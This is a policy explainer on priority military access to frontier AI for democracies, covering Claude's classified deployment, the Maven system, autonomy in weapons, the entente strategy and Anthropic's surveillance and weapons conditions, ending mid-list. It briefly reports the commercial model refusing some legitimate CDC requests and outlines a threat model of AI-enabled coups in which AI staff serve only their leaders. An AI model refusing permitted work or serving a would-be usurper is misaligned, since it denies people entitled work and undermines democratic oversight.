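# Priority military access to frontier AI for democracies: the case, the conditions and the critics

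## What military access to frontier AI means

Military access to frontier AI means that armed forces and intelligence agencies can use the most capable general-purpose AI models, which private companies build and sell mainly to civilians. Some AI developers and officials argue for priority access, meaning that democratic states should get the strongest models, and the advanced chips that run them, before autocratic rivals do and on better terms. Others accept military use but would forbid particular applications, and some oppose any military use. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. Its Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, has worked with commercial models since 2024, and a 2026 lawsuit made public contract details that usually stay private.

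### General models and the narrow software in weapons

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of the US Congress, defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are trained on large datasets and serve many purposes. The best known are Claude (Anthropic), ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI), all built around large language models. These models learn the patterns of language from enormous quantities of text, and the same model can summarise a report, write code or draft a plan. With access to other software, it can also work as an agent, carrying out a series of steps with little or no further direction.

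The AI already in missiles and drones is much narrower than a frontier model. A homing missile's software compares sensor readings with a target's signature and steers towards the match. A vision program on a drone may recognise tanks and do nothing else. These programs are small enough to run on the weapon, while a frontier model needs racks of specialised chips in a data centre, and users reach it over a network.

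The two kinds of software also need different testing. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that AI in weapons have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. This works for a tank recogniser, because engineers can show it thousands of images and count the misses. But nobody can list every use of a model that will attempt almost any request, and a good score on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

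### From the laboratory to the analyst

Claude's route into the American military is the easiest to trace because the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out facts about it that neither Anthropic nor the government disputed.

Claude entered the military's classified networks through a contractor, Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude would run inside Palantir's platform on servers supported by Amazon. Where the model runs matters because the classified networks, SIPRNet for secret material and JWICS for top secret, have no connection to the outside, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). An analyst on one of these networks cannot send a secret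 report to a company's public website, so a copy of the model has to run inside the network.

The department grades cloud systems by "Impact Level" according to the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes Level 6 as covering data up to secret and Level 7 as covering highly restricted data. Palantir already held Level 6 accreditation, so Claude, which Palantir hosted, could be used in a secret environment under that accreditation.

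The department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The ordinary commercial model can refuse legitimate government work, as it did that year with some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation for Levels 4 and 5, and in July the department's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts of the same size. By July, Claude had been available on Palantir's secret-level platform for about eight months.

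Cloud providers and the department then test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic answers questions and takes feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. After deployment, the company cannot see what users ask, change the model or switch it off. The model stays as it was on delivery until a newly trained one replaces it. A monitoring tool assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

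The remaining limits are in the usage policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do with an AI company's model. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military platforms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and it had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described these limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. A supplier in this position has most of its influence before it delivers the model.

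Military users often reach frontier AI through the Maven Smart System. The system descends from Project Maven, which Google designed in the 2010s to help analysts search huge volumes of video and left in 2018, according to Defense One (2026). Palantir's documentation now lists generative AI as one of the system's six basic functions, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The others include target management, planning, and detecting objects with computer vision.

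A strike runs through the system roughly as follows. Software scans satellite feeds for troop movements and possible targets (Al-Monitor, 2026). According to Vision of Humanity, a site on peace and conflict research, the system recommends weapons and ranks courses of action once someone formally identifies a target, and an officer either authorises the strike or sends the file up for further approval. A user then picks an aircraft or other asset, orders the strike and watches the result on surveillance feeds. Claude had a modest documented role, which was to put intelligence reports into plain language and let officers question the system in ordinary sentences.

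AI may have taken on a larger role in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* cites an unnamed defence official who says that operators give a generative model a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, taking account of where aircraft are, and that people then review the ranking. One anonymous official is weak evidence for such an important detail, but the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also cites reports that AI has proposed, located and ranked hundreds of targets in Iran.

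Claude has since lost most of this work to competitors, after Anthropic refused to let the War Department use it for "all lawful purposes". By May 2026 the department had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their products on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. In September the under secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic.

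Most military staff encounter these models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal that opened in December 2025 for some three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. It offers Gemini and, since August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok. People use it for planning documents, policy, logistics and travel forms. The department counted 1.3 million users in the first five months and "hundreds of thousands of agents". But one official who uses the portal told Vincent that the official could not build agents there or connect it to an inbox, and that twenty minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the department counts simple preset assistants as agents. Either way, a soldier and a paying civilian may get very different amounts of work out of models with the same name.

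### From decision support to full autonomy

The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in April that the department has not published the full range of its uses. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The other uses that people argue about are proposing targets and guiding weapons. These uses differ greatly in how much they leave to a machine.

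A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to approve. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when engineers wrote the rules by hand as decision trees, and lists the machine-learning versions that now recognise vehicles in images or draft briefings. It argues that an objection to one kind of military AI often doesn't hold for another, and that debates about "AI" in general hide this. The table sets out the steps between software that advises and a weapon that acts alone.

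| Degree of autonomy | Who chooses the target | Example | Common US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A person, from options that software proposes | A ranked list of targets for an officer to review | None; the system is not a weapon |
| Partially autonomous weapon | A person, before the attack | A missile that steers itself to the tank its operator picked | Semi-autonomous, "human in the loop" |
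| Supervised autonomous weapon | Software, while a person watches and can stop it | A ship's defences against a salvo of incoming missiles | Operator-supervised, "human on the loop" |
| Fully autonomous weapon | Software, with no further human decision | A munition that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous, "human out of the loop" |

Intelligence analysis, planning and target proposals belong in the top row, as does everything officials and reporters have described Claude doing on Maven. Weapon guidance belongs in the second row, or lower if the software can pick a new target itself. That boundary is hard to maintain with drones. An operator may choose a target and leave the last stretch of the flight to software because jamming will cut the radio link, which Wood and colleagues call "last mile targeting". If the target has moved by then, the software may pick the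 vehicle beside it, a choice the operator did not make.

The table has no row for cyber operations. Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an AI agent that broke into an enemy network without supervision. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which appears to leave out most decision support.

Human approval may be a weaker safeguard in the top row than it appears. Wood and colleagues describe a common worry about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a machine suggests, and an officer who quickly approves a long list of proposals may add little judgement of their own. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that decision-support systems have drawn far less international debate than the uses in the bottom row. They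 add that Anthropic's two restrictions might still allow its model to help with targeting so long as a person gives the order.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The classification depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous if an operator has picked its target. The operator may also pick a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class. A munition sent to destroy that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if sent to find any tank of the same model. Weapons that a person supervises and can stop also count as autonomous, because they need no human input to attack.

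The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though some need senior approval. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The government has deliberately kept the word "appropriate" flexible.

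No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) write in *Meaningful Human Command* that the American one is the most commonly cited, and that most scholars see autonomy as a spectrum with no sharp cutoff. A December 2025 draft from the group of government experts that meets under a UN weapons convention, quoted by Dorsey and colleagues, describes weapons and other components that work together as a single system and can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. On a natural reading, this could cover a simple drone that takes its targets from a powerful model in a distant data centre, which is the most likely way for a frontier model to become part of a weapon.

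A ban's scope depends on its definitions. In 2018 China publicly supported a legal ban, but Hepworth and colleagues judge the criteria China attached to be technologically and logically implausible.

A second term, meaningful human control, also lacks an agreed definition. It refers to the standard that people must understand and direct each use of force. The UN expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues reject the older phrase because it assumes that a person manages each machine closely, while officers increasingly set a goal and leave the details to the machines, as they do with human subordinates. States remain divided over whether any such wording should bind them. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews,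 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

### Five positions

Five positions dominate the argument over who should have these models and on what terms, and a person can hold more than one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI and uses it to defend itself and to bargain with autocracies. Anthropic also holds that suppliers should refuse to let even democratic governments use their models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Department of War answers that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses a model, and that suppliers should have no further say. Critics of an AI arms race argue that pursuing a lead speeds up a contest that leaves every side less safe. Opponents of autonomous weapons, including the International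 Committee of the Red Cross, want binding international limits on machines that choose whom to attack, whichever government owns them.

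## The case for arming democracies first

Dario Amodei set out the best-known case for priority access in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about his hopes that AI will help cure diseases and reduce poverty. On war and government, however, he saw "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy, because both sides in a conflict can use it and because surveillance and propaganda suit autocrats. He concluded that democracies would have to secure an advantage deliberately.

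The case concerns systems that Amodei calls "powerful AI", or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that such systems could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

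Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which made leadership in AI official policy. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, restates the case with China as the rival.

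Several supporters of this view would gain if governments took their advice. Anthropic sells models to defence customers and competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chip supply it wants to cut off. The Decoder reported that critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition. Aschenbrenner founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University. The American government would lead the coalition that the strategy calls for.

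### The argument in six steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI will decide the military balance between states.
2. It will also free rulers from needing soldiers and police who might refuse orders, so an autocracy that has it could become permanent.
3. Only a state with comparable AI can defend itself against these uses.
4. AI that builds better AI may let whoever is ahead pull further ahead.
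5. Autocracies will keep building even if democracies stop.
6. So democracies must get there first, stay ahead, and use the technology to defend themselves.

NSM-25 assumes much less. It warns that the United States risks "losing ground to strategic competitors" if the government is slow to adopt AI, and that losing its edge would weaken human rights and democratic norms abroad. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, summed up the premise as a need to keep the American lead in the most advanced models. That could be true even if nobody ever builds a country of geniuses, but it would then justify the fairly ordinary policy of buying good software quickly. The more drastic parts of the programme depend on stronger forecasts.

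### Why AI might decide wars

Amodei compares a country without powerful AI, facing a military that has it, to mice at war with humans. In his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines how a government might divide up 100 million virtual geniuses. Ten million each could work on strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research and intelligence. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

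Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the coalition's equipment was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

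The comparison shows the effect a decades-long gap in finished equipment can have. A two-year lead in software would produce a gap like that only if AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years and factories built the results in large numbers. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the weapons, but he grants that nobody knows how much friction there will be. Amodei himself gave a reason for doubt in a 2024 essay, arguing that AI will speed up science less than its intelligence alone would suggest because experiments take time. Engineers would still need repeated test firings to develop a new interceptor, for example.

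A lead in software turns into a military advantage much faster in cyber operations than elsewhere, because the model itself can do the work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into attacks by itself. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs with it in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the paper argues, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. This is good evidence that a head start of some months matters in cyber operations, but much weaker evidence that it matters for tanks and ships.

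### Rule without enforcers

A government that wants to fire on a crowd or read everyone's letters has always needed people to do it, some of whom refuse. Amodei fears that AI will remove this limit and lists four tools that could do so.

- Fully autonomous weapons could put down dissent at home as well as defeat armies abroad.
- Surveillance systems could read all electronic communication and compile a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.
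- Propaganda could come from a personal AI agent that has known its user for years.
- A strategic adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan how to combine the other three.

Aschenbrenner adds that a robotic army would end the risk of a coup, historically one of the main ways dictators fall. He says he doesn't know which values are right and wants societies to keep the ability to correct their mistakes, so his worry is not simply that "our values are better".

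For the same reason, a balance of power would not satisfy Amodei. If several blocs had powerful AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people indefinitely, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Anthropic's main evidence is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and intercepted communications to control ethnic minorities. The software extends repression there, but the system still relies on a very large number of police, and no known state can yet do without them.

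A democratic lead in AI would not in itself protect anyone in Xinjiang, because a government that watches its own citizens doesn't have to outsmart another country's AI. It only needs models that can read messages and flag disloyalty, and models a year or two behind the frontier may be good enough. Supplying the Pentagon with better models would do little directly for people in Xinjiang. Denying China chips might help somewhat, since reading a billion people's messages takes a great deal of compute, and so might using the lead as leverage in negotiations.

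### Nuclear weapons and countermeasures

Amodei gives three reasons why nuclear weapons might not protect a country from conquest by an attacker with powerful AI. First, the AI might defeat the deterrent by finding ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Second, a takeover by surveillance and propaganda may never present a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Third, an attacker might use a drone swarm, expecting that the government would not start a nuclear war over it. Such an attack could be worse than a conventional one but still less terrible than a nuclear one, so the government might indeed hold back.

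Aschenbrenner is much more confident. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, using mouse-sized drones to sabotage them and thousands of interceptors to stop each missile the rival still launched.

Amodei admits that none of this may be feasible. He claims only that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence, and he wants nuclear-armed democracies to strengthen their arsenals against such attacks.

 

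The argument that an attacker might strike in the belief that the defender won't use its nuclear weapons depends on the least new technology. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using theirs. But neither country's survival was at stake, so these cases do not show that a nuclear state would let itself be conquered.

Another objection is that defences will improve along with attacks. Drones can shoot down drones, and better AI helps people repair software as well as break into it. Amodei agrees but argues that such defences will work only for a country whose AI is about as capable as the attacker's.

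### Why parity would not be enough

Amodei argues that democracies need to lead their rivals because AI may soon design its own successors, so whoever gets there first keeps pulling away. Without that feedback loop, matching rivals could be enough even if comparable AI is the only defence, since two equal sides could hold each other in check. Anthropic describes the same loop in terms of hardware. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments, which produce better methods, and the better models then help with the next round.

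In a note to his first essay, in 2024, Amodei predicted that AI that improves AI would matter less than readers might imagine. But by January 2026, AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought models able to build the next generation on their own might be only one or two years away.

The claim fits awkwardly with his other forecasts. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible". His 2026 essay allows for a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. A runaway lead would have no such limit. The two views are compatible if a lead matters most during a short period when AI is changing fastest, but then the outcome depends on how the coalition uses those years.

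Amodei and Aschenbrenner give different reasons for forecasting that autocracies will not stop developing AI. Amodei argues that the technology is too valuable, and enforcement too weak, for any agreement to hold. He told ChinaTalk that treaties might make things "10% safer", and that truly compelling evidence of danger to every country could change his mind. Aschenbrenner argues that an AI agreement would be less stable than the arms control of the 1980s, which worked because each side kept thousands of warheads and so had little to gain by cheating. Cheating on an AI agreement would bring a far larger advantage if a lead of a few months were decisive.

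Supporters of this view also say that a lead makes AI safer. Closely matched laboratories have reason to skip tests, and their governments have reason not to regulate them. Amodei suggested in the same interview that a country two years ahead could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. Restricting a rival's access to chips widens the lead without requiring the leading country to move faster. However, a lead only makes caution possible. American companies also race one another, and Amodei accepts that restraining them would take laws that apply to them all.

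### The entente strategy

Amodei took the name "entente strategy" from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use its military superiority as leverage, and would offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off giving up the contest. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991".

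It is less clear what the adversaries would be agreeing to. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons. In his 2024 essay, Amodei hopes that AI will carry uncensored information into autocracies and help dissidents bring down their rulers. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025), a supportive article in the *Journal of Political Risk*, describes a sequence in which Beijing gets civilian AI if it stops threatening its neighbours, AI then defeats Beijing's censorship, and the Chinese people demand reform.

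A government that read this plan would have little reason to accept the first stage. Aschenbrenner's offer is easier to accept, but it leaves the population under the automated repression that the argument was meant to prevent. Amodei came closer to Aschenbrenner in the ChinaTalk interview, where he said that the plan was not to "crush our adversaries" and that the United States should negotiate international rules "from a place of strength". Tegmark rejects the whole strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion* as harmful to American security.

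### What priority access consists of

The first of the programme's three parts is denial. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI, and he would sell neither to China, even if powerful AI were a long way off. He thinks China will develop its own chip industry whatever happens and that sales only help it in the meantime. Anthropic also wants the government to act against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger one's outputs to copy its abilities. But Amodei told ChinaTalk that American companies could still let China benefit from AI by renting out models for drug development or energy research, while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs or finding submarines. They could do this only while the models stayed on their own servers.

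The second part is supplying democratic armed forces and intelligence agencies. A lead in developing AI is of little military use if the armed forces adopt it slowly, and Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster. NSM-25 directed agencies to speed up procurement and the approval of AI for classified systems. Amodei wants intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which goes well beyond defence, though he would limit what governments may do with it at home.

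The third part is supplying allies and states under attack. Amodei gives high priority to Ukraine, and to Taiwan because of the cyberattacks against it. His later essay calls for mutual defence, in which members would pool intelligence, AI-led cyberdefences, drones and compute for classified work. He does not set out terms of supply, such as which models Ukraine would get or who would run them.

### Which states qualify

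The argument assumes that someone can say which states are democracies. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he is concerned about a form of government, and that his view would be "completely different" if China had liberalised. But he gives no test for that form of government and names no body to apply one. Corr would start with the G7 and NATO, but NATO includes Turkey, which several widely used indices do not class as a democracy.

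Amodei's later essay moves towards a test of conduct. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, and less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. This is more practical than arguing over which countries count as democracies, but someone would still have to judge whether members complied, even though each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Compliance would also be hard to check, since Amodei warns that a seizure of power with AI could happen in secret.

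American policy has used looser tests. NSM-25 called for developing AI jointly with "select allies and partners" and gave the Defense Department 150 days to study the idea and list potential partner states. The deadline fell in March 2025, after a new administration had taken office. According to MeriTalk, President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan offers American AI technology to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". Later that year the United States launched Pax Silica, an AI supply chain pact. The Daily Star's *US launches pact for AI supply chains* lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as the first signatories, and Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve 'Pax Silica' Through AI* adds the United Kingdom.

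| Scheme | Who can join | What members get |
|---|---|---|
| Entente strategy (Amodei, 2024) | Democracies, then countries that support their strategy | A share in the benefits of powerful AI |
| Later coalition proposal (Amodei) | Democracies, then states that meet its standards | Chips, chip-making equipment, mutual defence |
| NSM-25 (2024) | "Select allies and partners" | Possible joint development and use of AI |
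| AI Action Plan (2025) | Any country willing to join | American hardware, models, software and standards |
| Pax Silica | Countries that host leading technology companies | Secure supply chains and joint projects |

None of the three government schemes requires a member to be a democracy. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, has since joined Pax Silica, and the State Department called it "an indispensable partner in this coalition", according to a report carried by MEXC. Amodei worries about undemocratic countries with large data centres because their governments could seize the machines, though he ranks them third, after the Chinese Communist Party and democracies themselves. He concedes that data centres there might help democracies compete, but advises caution.

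### What allies receive

For now, the American government and a few American companies decide who gets the strongest models. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview. In the good scenario of its *2028* paper, every frontier lab is in the United States.

Allies cannot easily change this by spending. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private American investment in AI reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match that amount. Lawfare describes how France and others are building their own computing capacity anyway.

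But the United States needs its allies too. Anthropic's list of companies behind the most advanced chips includes firms from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so Washington cannot keep those chips from China on its own. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) argues that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure, and that a coalition should pool its power supplies, capital and supply chains. Allies that give up sales to China could reasonably ask for access to the best models in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a formal arrangement of this kind through an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

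The form of access matters as much as the promise of it. If an ally rents a model that runs on American servers, the supplier can cut it off at any time. That protects the coalition against a member that turns to repression, but it leaves the ally dependent on Washington's goodwill. If the ally gets a copy for its own closed network, as the Pentagon did with Claude, nobody can take it back. President Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) in June 2026. Under it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must ensure that no outside entity can disable or alter, without prior approval, an AI system on which American forces depend. Allied forces would presumably want the same assurance.

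NSPM-11 also replaced NSM-25, removing its repeated commitments to human rights and civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the new memorandum as speeding up adoption and revoking some of the Biden administration's restrictions. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies now have little guidance on how to protect those rights. An ally that relied on the 2024 text would have seen the leading member change its rules within twenty months.

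## The case for conditions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance

A government that gets the strongest AI to resist autocrats could also use it against its own citizens. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks this danger second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and ranks AI companies, including his own, fourth. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which people need to survive but which can also attack the body. He says democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

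Amodei sorts the four tools he fears by whether a democracy could have a good reason to use them. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines" that no democracy should cross. Fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists are harder cases because a democracy may need them for its defence. He wants close scrutiny and guardrails for these.

Anthropic's conditions for the Department of War only partly match this scheme. The company refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, one use from each group. Neither restriction covers propaganda, and a forum post, *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation?*, asks why. Anthropic also advertises operational planning, an early form of the AI strategist, as a use of Claude. Bargaining may explain some of this. According to the U.S. District Court for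 the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions during the negotiations but held out for these two, so they are the least it would accept and probably not everything Amodei objects to.

### Two refusals on different grounds

A day before the department's deadline, Amodei's (2026) *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* gave a different reason for each refusal. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and thinks it is legal in some cases only because the law has not caught up with AI. But he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

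He objects to fully autonomous weapons for now. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them and that the guardrails they need don't exist yet. He had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but he said it had not accepted. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons, which he called vital to the defence of democracy in Ukraine.

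The objections based on reliability and principle overlapped in private. In emails that the court describes, Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a worry about reliability. A better model would remove that worry but not the objection of principle, because a surveillance system that never made mistakes would be more frightening than one that did.

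Either condition could become unnecessary. If Congress required agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' records in bulk, the law would prevent much of what the surveillance condition is meant to prevent. Amodei says he would support new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment. The weapons condition could be dropped without a new law once the models and the oversight were good enough.

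### What evidence would lift the refusal on weapons

Amodei sets no threshold in either text, but he compares the weapons with "highly trained, professional troops". That comparison suggests testing whether a weapon can tell combatants from civilians at least as well as soldiers doing the same job, including when an enemy is jamming its sensors or trying to fool it.

Showing that serious errors are rare takes many trials. If a weapon makes no serious error in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below one in 1,000, but only in conditions like those of the trials. They would also have to start again with each new model.

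Showing that oversight of autonomous weapons is adequate requires establishing who can order them to attack, who can stop them, and whether anyone outside the chain of command would find out about misuse. Test firings cannot establish any of this. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to take part in oversight. A statute giving congressional inspectors access to the weapons' records would be evidence of adequate oversight.

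He also hasn't said who would judge the evidence. At present Anthropic would decide when to lift its own condition, and it would have a commercial reason to do so early. Joint research would at least have given the company and the department the same test results to debate.

### Surveillance with records that anyone can buy

The surveillance that Amodei has in mind starts with the purchase of commercial data. Phone apps record where their users go and sell the data to brokers. A government agency then buys location data on millions of people, and no judge reviews the purchase.

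American law treats the government's purchase of data differently from a demand for the same data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended that reasoning to shorter periods. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that agencies apply these rulings only to data they force a company to produce. A 2022 intelligence report quoted by The Spokesman-Review found that agencies regard purchased data as "publicly available information" and so feel free to analyse it without a warrant.

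The military already buys such data, though it does not disclose how much. Just Security cites a 2020 press report that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

AI matters most in the next step, when an analyst joins the records. Older software linked datasets through shared identifiers, such as phone numbers. Suppose one dataset shows a phone that is usually at a certain address overnight and was once at a political rally, while another holds anonymous posts criticising the government. Older software could not connect them without a shared identifier. A language model can compare the content and style of the posts with writing that people have published under their own names.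 Just Security cites studies in which models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles, and others in which they inferred people's politics from text that did not state them. An analyst could also ask a model who in the data is likely to join a protest.

Until recently, surveillance took too much labour to apply to everyone. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, imagines a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. The agency would save such a rare person for its most important targets, whereas a model that understands every dialect makes extra surveillance almost free. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists argues in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that governments used to be limited by how much data they could collect and are now limited by how much they can analyse. Amodei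 thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in a public place without breaking the constitution. Nobody could sort through that many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

The example was apparently a live issue in the negotiations. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the department wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* describes this as the issue that remained on the last day, but it relies on the same newspaper, so it is not independent confirmation. Scott's employer, EPIC, campaigns against government purchases of such data. The department says law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans,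 but according to Just Security it doesn't count buying data as surveillance. Both sides could therefore promise to oppose "mass domestic surveillance" and still disagree about this case.

Anthropic has not defined "mass surveillance" either. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports the company's lawsuit but notes that the term has no settled meaning in American law. On a loose reading, it would include cameras at the Pentagon's entrance that match every face against a list of terrorists, and it might include a dataset showing where Americans live in an area the military is thinking of bombing. Wittes would ban only covert bulk collection and let Claude analyse whatever the government already holds. This would be clearer, but it would permit the step that worries Amodei, which is using AI to join records that an agency can buy without it. To cover that step, a definition would have to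 include the result, such as profiles of large numbers of Americans whom nobody suspects of anything.

Anthropic also draws its line in an odd place. According to a New Yorker report that Scott cites, the company was willing to let its models analyse data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and they pick up Americans' messages too. So Claude could apparently read some Americans' private messages but not analyse purchased records of where they had been. The best defence is that Congress has debated and repeatedly authorised Section 702 but has never voted to approve purchases of location data. The House passed a bill to restrict them in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

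### Fingers on the button

Amodei describes a deeper worry about autonomous weapons in his essay but not in the February statement. He fears there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways advanced AI could let someone seize power without the help of soldiers and officials, even in an established democracy.

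- Military or political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
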